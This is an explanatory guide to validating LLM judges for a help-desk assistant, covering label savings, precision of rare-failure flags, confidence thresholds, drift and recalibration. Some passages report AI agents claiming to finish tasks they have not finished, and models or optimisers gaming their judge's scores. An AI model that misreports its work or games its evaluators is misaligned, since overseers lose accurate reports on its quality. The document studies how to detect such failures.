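A better judge would save more reviews, but the savings are limited when the assistant it grades is very good. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge is right no more often than the assistant. The floor, n*(1 − ρ²), is then at least half of n*, so the judge can at best halve the number of human labels.

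Suppose human reviewers would pass 90 of 100 conversations, and the judge agrees with them on 90 of the 100. The most useful judge with that level of agreement fails all 10 bad conversations and 10 good ones. Its ρ² is 0.44, so even this judge would reduce the number of human reviews needed by only 44%.

The proof assumes pass/fail labels, random sampling and a correction that is right on average. It also compares how often the judge is right with how often the model passes, which is most natural when judging the task is about as hard as doing it. This is roughly true when a judge checks a multiple-choice answer by working out its own. It is less likely to be true at the help desk, where the judge can have the refund policy in its prompt and only has to compare the reply with it.

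The limit is higher when the judge makes fewer mistakes than the model. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could make each human label worth up to four labels. For "answers the question", the assistant fails 23% of the time and the judge is wrong 11% of the time, so the limit is slightly above four. But with a ρ² of 0.47, each label is worth only about 1.9, which saves less than half the human reviews.

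Measured savings were often smaller than the limit. Dorner and colleagues tested judges on MT-Bench and on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. The judges saved more than half the labels only when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B on MMLU. Savings increased when judges gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, but Llama 3.1 405B still saved less than half the labels when grading the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These models are now old, but the proof doesn't depend on particular models, so the same limit applies whenever a new judge grades an assistant at least as accurate as the judge.

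### Thresholds, and why a small pilot can mislead

Arawjo ran simulations to find out how good a judge has to be to justify the trouble of using one:

| ρ² | Approximate kappa | What the judge adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | – | Each human label is worth about 2.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | Each human label is worth about 1.5 |
| Below 0.2 | Below 0.43 | Too little to rely on, so human labels alone are the better choice |

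Arawjo also recommends at least 30 human labels per condition (at the help desk, for each assistant) and never fewer than 15. These minimums keep the statistical methods valid, but they don't make the estimate precise. With 30 labels, the margin of error for "answers the question" would still be about 11 points.

With very few human labels, PPI++ can give a worse estimate than the labels alone, because it uses those same labels to decide how much weight to give the judge. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for scores that follow a bell curve, PPI++ improves the estimate only if the correlation between the judge's scores and people's exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of human labels. That threshold is 0.28 for 15 labels and 0.19 for 30.

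The usual confidence interval is narrower than the human-only interval even when the estimate is worse, so its width doesn't reveal the problem. In an experiment on protein data with 20 labels and a correlation of 0.81, the PPI++ interval contained the true value only 87% of the time. Mani and colleagues analyse a remedy that splits the labels in half and uses each half to set the judge's weight for the other.

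A small pilot can also ruin the plan itself. Suppose the company labels 30 conversations to estimate ρ² for "answers the question", and people pass 23 of them. The judge is wrong 11% of the time, so it should make about three mistakes, but it could easily make one or five:

| Judge's mistakes in the pilot | Estimated ρ² | Reviews planned for a five-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 wrong pass | 0.82 | 49 |
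| 2 wrong passes, 1 wrong fail | 0.50 | 136 |
| 3 wrong passes, 2 wrong fails | 0.26 | 201 |

The chance of one mistake or none is about 14%. A company that got the first result would plan 49 reviews when it needs 145, and its margin of error would be almost nine points instead of five. The final interval would show the wider margin, so the company's answer would be less precise than planned, but not false. Kim advises planning with a deliberately low ρ², or calculating the number of reviews for a range of plausible values.

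### A budget for the help desk

Suppose the company can afford 400 reviews and wants to know whether its new assistant is better than the old one. It could spend them like this:

| Purpose | Conversations | Readers for each | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting the judge's prompt | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Checking that reviewers agree, and estimating pass rates | 50 | 3 | 150 |
| Estimating pass rates | 200 | 1 | 200 |
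| Total | 300 | | 400 |

The first 50 conversations can't count towards the estimates, because the company will have tuned the judge on them. They are also too few to compare many judges or fit a complex method of combining their verdicts. In *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026) count the human labels used to choose judges, combine their verdicts and check the result against a single limit. In 16 of 20 tests with a pool of seven judges, simple ways of combining verdicts had a lower error than a table of every possible pattern of verdicts, because a limited number of labels can't cover so many patterns.

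The other 250 conversations are a random sample, 125 from each assistant, with the same share of the judge's passes and fails. Reviewers grade all three criteria. If the true pass rates are about 80%, 77% and 60%, and the judge is equally accurate on both assistants, the company can expect these 95% margins on the difference between them:

| Criterion | ρ² | Margin without the judge | Margin with the judge |
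|---|---|---|---|
| States the policy correctly | 0.72 | 9.9 points | 5.2 points |
| Answers the question | 0.47 | 10.4 points | 7.6 points |
| Shows understanding of the customer | 0.06 | 12.1 points | 11.8 points |

For "shows understanding of the customer", the human reviews do almost all the work, and the company might as well leave the judge out.

No way of dividing 400 reviews will reliably detect a small improvement. An 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in "answers the question" would take about 590 reviews per assistant, even with this judge, by the formula for comparing two groups in Chen and colleagues' power analysis. Using the same customer questions for both assistants could lower that number. The company should decide before it starts whether a five-point difference would change its choice of assistant. If only a difference of 11 points or more would, 400 reviews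 are about enough.

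## Acting on single verdicts and finding rare failures

The company can correct an average just by knowing how often the judge is wrong. But before it acts on a single conversation, for example by warning a customer about a dangerous repair, it has to know whether the judge's verdict on it is right. This is hardest to know when the judge is looking for something rare.

### Why most flags can be wrong

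Suppose 1% of the 100,000 conversations contain dangerous advice. The judge catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

| | Judge: flag | Judge: no flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Safe | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

The judge classifies 95% of all conversations correctly, but only 900 of its 5,850 flags (15%) are correct. There are 99 safe conversations for every dangerous one, so even a small error rate on the safe ones produces thousands of false alarms.

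The company can still recover the average. The judge flags 5.85% of conversations, and the Rogan–Gladen correction turns that into (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), which is exactly 1%. The company would have to know the false-alarm rate very precisely, because if it thought the rate was 4%, its estimate would be 2.2%. But the correction can't identify which 900 flags are right.

Researchers call the share of flags that are right the precision:

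precision = sensitivity × prevalence / [sensitivity × prevalence + false-alarm rate × (1 − prevalence)].

Changing one number at a time shows which of them matters most:

| Change to the example | Flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,850 | 15% |
| The judge catches every dangerous conversation | 5,950 | 17% |
| It wrongly flags 1% of safe conversations, not 5% | 1,890 | 48% |
| It wrongly flags 0.1% of safe conversations | 999 | 90% |
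| Only one conversation in a thousand is dangerous | 5,085 | 2% |

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at Pinterest, which measures how often its users see content that breaks its rules. If 0.1% of content breaks a rule and a model wrongly flags just 0.1% of the rest, about half its flags will be wrong. Pinterest therefore tunes its prompts mainly to reduce false alarms, while keeping the share of violations caught above a minimum.

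Some judges do much worse than the one in the example. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that look for faulty citations, calculates that if 2% of citations are faulty, only 4% of GPT-5.1's flags would be right. A flagged citation would be just twice as likely to be faulty as one picked at random. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught fewer faulty citations but raised far fewer false alarms, so 9.3% of its flags would be right.

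Flags with a precision of 15% are still worth reading. If people read 400 random flags, they will find about 62 dangerous conversations, compared with about four in 400 random conversations. Reading all 5,850 flags would take roughly 490 hours, compared with 8,300 hours for every conversation. Reviewers should use the flags to choose what to read first, and should decide for themselves what happens to the customer.

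If the company can read only a fixed number of flagged cases, it should estimate what share of all failures those cases will contain. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) measured this share for AI agents that report finishing a task when they haven't. When each method could flag 10% of sessions, the best LLM judge found 13% of these false successes, with an interval of 8% to 17%. Picking sessions at random would find 10% on average. A small conventional classifier found 72%, so an LLM is the wrong tool for finding some kinds of failure.

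### How MagicSchool reduced its false alarms

MagicSchool makes AI tools for teachers and students, and uses LLM judges to find faults in their output. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company responded when false alarms came to dominate the judges' results. Over six months, the judges failed 140,000 of 2.5 million items, and a second model disagreed with 94% of those verdicts. The team then made three kinds of change to 21 evaluators, each of which looks for one fault.

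They ran some judges up to five times on the same item and flagged it only if it failed every run. They also chose a judge model separately for each evaluator. They made the rubrics more lenient, for example by telling the judge to fail a response only if the fault was unambiguous or dominated the response. The old rubric for sycophancy could fail a response for three phrases of praise close together. The new one requires at least five, and the praise must also displace the teaching.

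On a benchmark of 2,482 synthetic cases, the number of flags fell from 4,002 to 88 while correct flags rose from 24 to 43, so precision rose from 0.6% to 49%.

The improvement is surely real, but the exact figures are unreliable. The team checked the old flags partly with fixed rules and the new ones entirely by hand, and it measured the result on the same cases it had used to choose the settings. The 49% also depends heavily on two evaluators that look for malformed or cut-off responses. All 30 of their flags were correct, compared with 13 of the other 58 (22%).

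Repeated runs reduce random errors but not consistent ones. Suppose a conversation is flagged only if it fails all five runs, and the runs are independent. A harmless conversation with a 50% chance of failing each run will be flagged only 3% of the time, but a dangerous one with a 90% chance will be flagged only 59% of the time. When Rohlfs and colleagues ran three critical evaluators three times instead of once, flags fell by about 40%. They think changes to the rubrics caused most of the drop, though they didn't test each change separately.

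To check that the evaluators could still catch severe failures, the team built a second synthetic set of 570 cases, with 12 to 79 per evaluator. Each case contained an obvious violation that a person had confirmed. All 21 evaluators caught all their cases, whereas the weakest had caught only 73% before the changes. With so few cases per evaluator, the true catch rate on failures like these could be as low as 73.5% for the evaluator with 12 cases and 95.4% for the one with 79.

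This test can't show how many real failures the evaluators catch. The team dropped borderline cases and, for most evaluators, cases where LLM judges disagreed with the human reviewers, which removed the failures a judge is likely to miss. It also rejected any setting for a critical evaluator that missed a case, so those evaluators had to score perfectly to be deployed. The test also leaves out any kind of failure that nobody thought of when writing the cases. Rohlfs and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and describe the result as a check on severe cases, not an estimate of how many failures the evaluators find.

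The help desk could copy the repeated runs, but it shouldn't require a fault to dominate the response, because one sentence telling a customer to open up a kettle while it's plugged in is dangerous even if the rest of the conversation is excellent.

### When a judge misses the failures instead

An LLM judge that rarely flags an item can appear accurate and still find almost none of the errors. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, tested whether LLMs could check the labels in BLiMP, a benchmark of English grammar. Each item is a pair of sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, and the label marks which one is acceptable. About 20 people had judged each of 348 pairs. For 19 pairs, or 5.5%, at most half of the people chose the sentence labelled acceptable.

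Three recent models also chose the better sentence in each pair. They matched the human majority on 93.7% to 95.3% of pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did on average (93.4%). But a judge that accepted every label would also have matched people on about 95% of pairs. The models found only 9% to 20% of the pairs whose labels people rejected, while a single person found 47%.

When the models rated each sentence separately, they found more of the pairs with rejected labels, between 38% and 52%, but at most 19% of their flags were right. The percentages are rough because there were only 19 such pairs. On a French benchmark with 112 such pairs, the models did better when choosing between sentences, finding 38% to 46%. A rejected label isn't necessarily a mistake, because speakers of different dialects may disagree.

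Tang and Qu also found that acting on flags automatically is risky. Some flagged pairs had labels that most people supported, and ten other language models scored 18.9 points lower on those pairs than on supported pairs without a flag. Deleting every flagged pair would remove many fair but difficult questions from the benchmark and make language models look better than they are. Tang and Qu advise sending flagged pairs to people instead.

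### Letting the judge decide only when it is confident

A company that has to act on single verdicts can accept only those in which the judge is confident. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, developed a way to do this for judges that compare two responses:

1. **Estimate confidence.** Show the judge a few examples of one person's past choices and record the probability it gives each answer. Repeat this with examples from other people, typically five in all, and average the probabilities. The higher average is the judge's confidence. If the simulated people disagree, confidence is low.
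2. **Set a threshold.** Collect about 500 items with human labels and choose a maximum error rate, such as 10%. Start with a very high threshold and calculate an upper bound on the judge's error rate above it. Lower the threshold step by step, stop the first time the bound exceeds 10%, and keep the last threshold that passed.
3. **Refer the rest.** Send items below the threshold to a stronger judge, which has its own threshold. If no judge is confident enough, abstain and leave the item to a person.

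The second step uses an upper bound because an observed error rate can be low by luck. Suppose 200 labelled items lie above a threshold and the judge is wrong on 12 of them, or 6%. The 90% upper bound is about 9%, so the threshold passes. At a lower threshold, the judge is wrong on 20 of 250, or 8%, but the upper bound is about 11%, so the threshold fails.

Jung and colleagues tested the method 1,000 times on summaries, each time with a different random calibration set. With a target of 90% agreement, the judges accepted 55.7% of items on average and reached the target in 90.8% of runs. On chatbot answers with a target of 85%, they accepted 63.2% and reached the target in 91% of runs. People disagreed more about the chatbot answers that the judges left undecided, so one person's verdict may not settle those cases either.

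If α is the maximum error rate and δ is the accepted risk of an unlucky calibration set, the method guarantees with probability at least 1 − δ that the judge will agree with the human majority on at least 1 − α of the items it accepts. In the experiments, δ was 10%. The guarantee applies to the average over all accepted items, so the judge could be right about 98% of refund conversations and 70% of warranty ones. It does not cover any particular item, or the items that the judge leaves undecided.

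For rare failures, that average can be high even when most flags are wrong. The dangerous-advice judge is right about 95% of conversations, so it would meet a 90% target without a threshold, even though 85% of its flags are wrong. The company would need a separate threshold for flags. To show with 90% confidence that at least 90% of flags above that threshold are right, it would have to label at least 22 of them, even if every one turned out to be right. A random sample of 300 conversations would contain only about 18 flags, about three of them right, so the company would have to draw a sample from the flagged conversations and label that.

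The guarantee holds only if the items to be graded resemble the calibration set. It would no longer apply, for example, if the company calibrated the judge on all conversations and then used it only on complaints. Small differences may do little harm. When Jung and colleagues calibrated on answers from some chatbots and tested on answers from others, the method still reached its target in over 90% of runs.

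Larger changes are riskier. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, tested a similar method on small models that choose from a fixed list of answers, after changing, for example, the subject or the mix of correct answers. The error rate exceeded a 10% target in 3 to 5 of 27 tests when they used a trained measure of uncertainty, and in 5 to 15 when they used the model's own probabilities. They point out that no method can guarantee an error rate under unseen changes.

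A later test of the original method had mixed results, even without a deliberate change. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (Jin, Tao and colleagues, 2026) repeated the method with newer open models and a target of 85%. The method succeeded in 90.8% of runs on one dataset, but 73.6% on another and 46.9% on a third. The researchers blame confidence scores that don't reliably rise with human agreement. Training a better score raised the lowest figure only to 51.6%.

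Their explanation seems incomplete. The method tests thresholds in a fixed order and stops at the first failure, so unreliable confidence scores should make it accept fewer items, not break the guarantee. Chance differences between test sets could explain some of the misses, but they shouldn't push the success rate below half. The experiments probably departed from the proof's assumptions in some other way. The company should therefore check its threshold on a fresh set of human labels before relying on it.

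Confidence is a poorer guide when the judge has many options. In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that the judge's confidence was less closely linked to human agreement as the number of responses rose from 5 to 20. To address this, they have the judge make a shortlist and then choose from it. The help desk's judge avoids this problem because it chooses only between pass and fail.

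*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) gives a version for right-or-wrong verdicts, which is more useful for the help desk. If the judge isn't confident, it searches the web and tries again, and it leaves the item to a person only if it is still unsure. The help-desk judge could look up the refund policy or the customer's order instead of searching the web. The proof covers a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the basic method uses the calibration labels to search for the best pair, so the paper also reports a stricter version that allows for the search.

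### Auditing the conversations that nobody flagged

People who read only the cases a judge flags won't learn what it missed. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders in *Catching One in Five*. The agent's automatic quality gate flagged none of 100 conversations, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them.

The judge behind the gate noted possible bugs in 125 of 220 conversations. But its rubric had no category for mistakes in the cart or in confirming an order, so 113 of its 114 notes about these ended up under "brand voice". The gate didn't use the judge's scores anyway, and failed a conversation only if the software broke down or a fixed check failed. No statistical correction can recover the true defect rate from a gate that flags nothing, so the team had to read conversations that had passed to find these defects.

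The help-desk company should therefore have people read a random sample of the 94,150 conversations that its judge didn't flag. Suppose they read 300 and find nothing dangerous. If a random sample of n items contains no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, which here is 1%. As many as 940 of the unflagged conversations could still be dangerous. The judge has caught 900, so it might be missing half of the dangerous advice.

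| Unflagged conversations read, with none dangerous | Dangerous conversations the judge could still have missed | Lowest plausible catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,800 | 24% |
| 300 | 940 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 280 | 76% |
| 3,000 | 90 | 91% |

In the example, the judge missed 100 conversations, and a random sample of 300 has a 73% chance of containing none of them. The audit will therefore probably find no misses, which can rule out a very bad judge but isn't enough to show that the judge is good. To show that it catches about 90% of dangerous advice, people would have to read roughly 3,000 conversations, far more than the company can review.

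The company can find more of the missed cases by labelling more of the items that are likely to be missed cases. Pinterest uses a risk score to choose which items to label, but it never treats the score as a label, and every item has a known, nonzero chance of selection. As in Kim's two-stage design, weighting the labels to account for those chances keeps the estimate unbiased, even if the risk score is poor.

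Suppose 10,000 of the unflagged conversations mention electricity, heat or blades, and 80 of the 100 missed cases are among them. If people read a random 200 from this high-risk group and 100 of the other unflagged conversations, they have about an 80% chance of finding at least one missed case, compared with 27% for a random sample of 300 from all the unflagged conversations. Each missed case they find in the high-risk group represents 50 conversations, and each one they find among the others represents about 840.

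A targeted audit gives a weaker guarantee about the low-risk conversations than a purely random one. If people review 100 of them and find nothing dangerous, as many as 2,500 of the other 84,000 could still be dangerous. A targeted audit is therefore better for finding failures, while a random one is better for showing that few remain. When people do find a missed case, they should work out why the judge passed it and search the unflagged conversations for others like it, because the judge may have made the same mistake many times.

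## Checking whether an earlier validation still holds

A validation describes one judge grading one set of conversations. If the company validated its judge in January, by June it may have a new assistant, different customers, or a judge whose provider has updated it. A difference between the items used to validate a judge and the items it now grades is called distribution shift. Together with changes to the judge itself, it gives four ways for a validation to go out of date:

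| Change | How it shows in the data |
|---|---|
| A new assistant | On freshly labelled conversations, the judge's average error has changed. Its scores alone may look normal |
| New customers, topics or languages | The mix of conversations changes, and the judge's error rates differ between the groups |
| A new judge model or prompt | The judge gives different grades to the same old conversations |
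| An assistant selected or trained to score well with the judge | The judge's pass rate rises while people's stays flat or falls |

Without new human labels, the company can detect a changed judge, but not the other three. Afrin and Shihab (2026) give a short proof in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*. Two possible Junes could have identical conversations and judge scores, yet people would pass 25% of the conversations in one and 75% in the other. Without human labels from June, any method would give the same estimate for both, so it would be at least 25 percentage points off in one of them. The proof allows for any change, however implausible, so it doesn't show that errors this large are likely.

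A few labels from the new task can help a lot. Afrin and Shihab fitted corrections for judges' stated confidence on one kind of task, such as maths, then applied them to another, such as summarising. In the main set of 448 transfers, a standard correction called Platt scaling made the confidence scores worse 34% of the time. Fitting it on 16 labels from the new task instead reduced that to 12%. Temperature scaling, a simpler correction, made the scores worse 13% of the time when transferred and 9% when fitted on the new labels. The judges were all small models, and most of the labels came from fixed rules instead of people.

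### When the judge itself changes

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models grade 2,377 student essays and compared five pairs, each an older and a newer model from the same provider. In every pair, one model graded more harshly than the other, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. A school that switched models between years could have seen its average fall by 133 points with no change in the essays. Correlation with human scores would have been a poor way to detect this shift, because it stayed between 0.47 and 0.56 for all 12 models even though their severity differed by up to 219 points.

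The remedy is an anchor set, a fixed collection of human-labelled items that the judge regrades regularly. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of Sunkavalli's five changes, but detecting the smallest change took about 100. A pass/fail verdict contains less information than a score out of 1,000, so the help desk should use all 250 conversations it has already labelled for its estimates as its anchor set.

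Asking the provider for a fixed version of the model helps, but may not be enough. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment in which the same dated version of GPT-4o gave opposite results in May and June 2026. The paper infers that the model changed without notice, but has no direct evidence of this. Providers also retire models, and Sunkavalli lost access to one judge partway through the study.

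An anchor set also helps the company tell whether a falling pass rate comes from the assistant or the judge. The anchor conversations never change, so a worse assistant can't affect their grades. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested this by replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, and the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs. When Li made the judge's prompt stricter instead, the method was right in 110 of 120 runs.

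Frequent checks need a stricter test. Li found that repeating an ordinary significance test after every new observation raised a false alarm in 75% of cases where nothing had changed. Even 12 independent monthly tests at the usual 5% level have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Requiring a p-value below 0.004 each month lowers that chance to about 5%.

Recalibrating a changed judge takes little work. As *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out, the company can run the new judge on its existing labelled conversations and calculate new error rates. It should also regrade old conversations with the new judge before plotting a trend, or the change of judge will look like a change in the assistant.

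Recalibration can't fix every new version of a judge, because no correction can recover differences between items that the judge now gives the same score. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) found that moving from Mistral 3.1 to 3.2 put 93% of scores on a single value.

### Languages that nobody tested

Many researchers validate a judge in English and assume that it works in other languages. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviews 33 papers that used LLM judges in multilingual work or in languages with little available data. In 23 of them, researchers compared the judge with human or other trusted labels in at least one language, but not always in the relevant languages. Mendonca and colleagues, for example, built a judge to evaluate conversations in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, but compared it with human ratings only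 in English.

Eight papers had no such check in any language. In one, Thakur and colleagues treated a judge's preferences as correct across 18 languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Yorùbá. In another, Duwal and colleagues relied on GPT-4o to grade Nepali text and cited earlier work on the model's multilingual coverage.

The evidence the review collects suggests that relying on an English validation for other languages is risky. Watts and colleagues found that judges agreed less with people when scoring single answers, particularly in Bengali and Odia. Hada and colleagues found that GPT-4 tended to give high scores when people disagreed, especially in languages with less data or a non-Latin script. These judges are old, and current ones are probably better in most languages, but an English validation can't show how much better.

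Suppose Portuguese conversations grow from 2% to 20% of the help desk's traffic. A random calibration set of 300 from before the change would include only about six in Portuguese, one or two of them failures. If the judge catches 70% of failures in English and 40% in Portuguese, its overall specificity falls from about 69% to 64%, although the judge hasn't changed. The company needs Portuguese-speaking reviewers to label a separate set of Portuguese conversations.

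Thresholds for accepting individual verdicts can fail in the same way. *SCOPE* (2026) set thresholds meant to limit a judge's error rate to 10%. With a threshold chosen on an easy benchmark, the error rate reached 20% on a harder one. When the benchmarks were swapped, the error rate was 3.5% to 6.7%, so the threshold was excluding verdicts that could have been accepted within the 10% limit.

### Testing the judge on each new assistant

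A new assistant can make the old error rates wrong even if customers ask exactly the same questions, because its replies may be longer or more confident. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, propose a direct test for this:

1. **Collect reference labels.** Get trusted labels, ideally from people, for a random sample of the old assistant's replies.
2. **Map the judge's scores to the labels.** Fit a curve that predicts the reference label from the judge's score. A higher score can never give a lower prediction, and the average prediction has to match the average label. (A more flexible version also uses the length of the reply.)
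3. **Grade the new assistant.** Run the judge on its replies, convert each score with the curve, and average the results.
4. **Check the curve.** Label 50 to 200 random replies from the new assistant. Subtract the curve's prediction from each label, and test whether the average difference is zero.
5. **Act on the result.** If the average is consistent with zero, keep using the curve. If it isn't, fit a new curve with labels from the new assistant, or don't report an absolute score for it.

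For a pass/fail judge, the curve is only two numbers. On "answers the question", people passed 91% of the conversations the judge passed and 20% of those it failed, so the company would count each judge pass as 0.91 and each fail as 0.20.

Landesberg and Narayan tested the method on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. The five systems were Llama 3.3 70B, a copy with a different random seed, a copy with different instructions, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and one that gave deliberately unhelpful answers. GPT-4.1 nano was the judge. The reference labels, on a scale from 0 to 1, came from GPT-5 rather than people.

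The curve fitted on the first system passed the check for the next three. For the unhelpful system the average difference was −0.31, so the curve overstated its absolute score by almost a third of the scale. The error didn't change the system's rank.

Ordinary 95% intervals around the judge's raw scores never contained the true value in 50 repetitions (leaving out the unhelpful system). A score of 0.8 from GPT-4.1 nano need not mean the same as 0.8 from GPT-5, and large samples make the interval too narrow to cover the difference. Intervals that used the curve and allowed for the uncertainty in fitting it contained the true value about 95% of the time. Raw scores were much better for ranking systems than for estimating their true values. They put 91% of pairs in the right order, compared with 94% for the best version of the method.

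Because GPT-5 supplied the labels, the experiment shows only that the method can predict one model's scores from another's. Human labels may be harder to predict, especially if the two OpenAI models share biases that people don't have. A separate experiment on programming tasks used automatic tests of the code as the reference. In that experiment, the check detected that GPT-4o mini overrated its own answers by 6.5 points out of 100.

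The unhelpful system was also an easy case. In the earlier example where the judge catches only 50% of the new assistant's bad answers instead of 70%, the curve would predict a pass rate of 80% when the true rate is 77%. With 100 labels, the check would detect this three-point error only about 15% of the time, and it would need about 900 labels to detect it 80% of the time. The company should therefore report the average error and its interval, which is about seven points either way with 100 labels, rather than only reporting that the judge passed.

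Landesberg and Narayan also suggest checking important groups separately, because errors in different groups can cancel out.

### The surrogate paradox

A judge's score is a surrogate, a cheap measurement that stands in for an expensive one. The surrogate paradox is that a change can raise the surrogate and lower real quality, even when the two are well correlated. Suppose the company tells its assistant never to sound unsure. The assistant now gives more wrong answers, but the judge finds them harder to spot:

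| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations that people pass | 77% | 70% |
| Good conversations the judge passes | 95% | 97% |
| Bad conversations the judge passes | 30% | 55% |
| Judge's pass rate | 80% | 84% |
| Correlation between judge and people | 0.68 | 0.53 |

The judge's pass rate rises by four points while the real pass rate falls by seven. The correlation is positive both before and after the change, and 0.60 for the two sets of conversations combined.

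The correlation only shows that good conversations tend to get better verdicts than bad ones. It doesn't show what will happen if a change to the assistant makes bad answers look good. Labels from the new version can reveal this. For example, if the old curve predicted a pass rate of 80% and the true rate were 70%, a check with 100 labels would detect the gap about three-quarters of the time.

### When people optimise for the judge's score

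The paradox becomes more likely when the company uses the judge to choose between versions. Suppose the company tries 20 equally good sets of instructions, and the judge's bias varies between them with a standard deviation of three points. The highest-scoring version will look almost six points better than average, entirely because of bias.

Training a model on a judge's scores repeatedly pushes the model toward outputs that the judge scores highly. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers trained models using small Qwen3 judges. All the models eventually got very high scores from the judge that had trained them. A stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, also graded the models, and its scores for those trained with judges that didn't reason before grading fell very low. Models trained with reasoning judges did better, but their scores from the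 stronger judge also fell as training continued. The stronger judge was itself an LLM, so its scores are only a substitute for human labels.

A system can come to exploit its judge's weaknesses without anyone intending it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic optimiser that began using certain keywords its judge was sensitive to, without being told about them. Imitating the wording raised the score more easily than doing the task more precisely. The paper reports a similar problem with the judge itself, which had adapted to the 10 cases used to tune it rather than to human judgement in general.

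A score the company used to pick a version is therefore poor evidence that the version is good. People should label fresh conversations from the chosen version, and if the company uses those labels to choose again, it will need another fresh set. A second judge that wasn't used in the selection can provide an early warning with little effort, but it may give high scores to the same tricks.

### Whether an old correction still works

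Researchers disagree about which correction is safer when the labels are old. Lee and colleagues favour Rogan–Gladen because it remains valid when the pass rate changes, as long as the judge's false-positive and false-negative rates don't. PPI is valid only if the judge's average error stays the same, and that error usually changes with the pass rate.

This table applies January's labels for "answers the question" to the judge's scores in June, under three possible changes:

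| Situation in June | True pass rate | Judge's pass rate | Rogan–Gladen | PPI | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing has changed | 77% | 80% | 77% | 77% | 77% |
| More bad answers, same error rates | 60% | 69% | 60% | 66% | 69% |
| As many bad answers, but the judge catches 50% of them, not 70% | 77% | 85% | 84% | 82% | 80% |
| Both changes | 60% | 77% | 72% | 74% | 75% |

Lee and colleagues are right about the second row. Their method does worst in the third row, because dividing by J magnifies the change in the judge's error rates. Every method is off by at least 12 points in the last row.

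Landesberg and Narayan tested the claim even though it counts against their own method. They varied the share of positive labels in the calibration set from 30% to 70%, while the true share in the test data stayed at about 51%. Rogan–Gladen's average bias stayed below 0.7 points, while their method was wrong by up to 14 points. When the shares matched, their method was more accurate, with a typical error of 0.9 points compared with 3.2 for Rogan–Gladen. But changing the mix of labels doesn't change the judge's error rates, so the test can't show how often those rates stay fixed in practice.

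The judge's error rates often won't stay the same as the data changes. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a response's length, its style or the type of prompt may affect the judge. They suggest estimating error rates separately for groups such as short and long responses, then combining the results. Grouping by language would handle the growth in Portuguese conversations, provided the company has enough labels in each language, but it wouldn't help if the bad answers within a group became harder to spot.

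Fresh random labels make the choice much less important. If people label a random sample of June's conversations, PPI can estimate the judge's error in June directly, without assuming that anything has stayed the same since January. With 200 fresh labels, the margin for "answers the question" would be about 4.6 points if the judge is still as accurate as before. The company should rely on old labels only when it can't get new ones, and then it should say which quantities it assumes haven't changed.

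### A schedule of rechecks

No study has established the best schedule, but this one would suit the help desk:

| When | What the company does | New human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Every month | Regrades its labelled conversations and looks for changed verdicts | None |
| Every three months | Has people label a random sample of recent conversations | 50 |
| The judge's model or prompt changes | Recalculates the error rates on labelled conversations from the current assistant | None, if there are enough |
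| A new assistant arrives | Has people label a random sample of its conversations before comparing it with the old one | 100 to 200 |
| A language or type of product passes 5% of traffic | Has qualified reviewers label conversations from that group | 50 to 100 |
| The company has picked a version by its judge score | Has people label fresh conversations from the winner and from the version it would replace | At least 100 for each |

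Fifty labels give a margin of about nine points on the judge's average error, so a single quarterly check can detect only a large change. If the assistant and the judge stay the same all year, the company can pool the four samples to reduce the margin to about 4.6 points.

The company should also decide in advance what it will do when a check fails:

- **Recalibrate** if the average error has moved but the judge still separates good conversations from bad ones. The new correction should use only labels collected since the change, unless it was the judge that changed.
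- **Restrict** the judge if the problem is confined to one language, product or assistant. People grade a sample from that group, and the company reports its pass rate from their labels alone.
- **Withdraw** the judge from a criterion if ρ² on fresh labels falls below about 0.2, where Arawjo advises using human labels alone. The company should also withdraw it if the assistant is learning from the judge's scores faster than people can label new conversations.

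The 0.2 rule doesn't work for dangerous advice, because ρ² is low for any rare failure even when the judge is good. Instead, the company should run the judge every month on the same set of conversations that people have confirmed as dangerous. If the judge starts to miss cases it used to catch, people should resume searching for dangerous advice themselves, starting with conversations about electricity, heat and blades, until the company fixes or replaces the judge.
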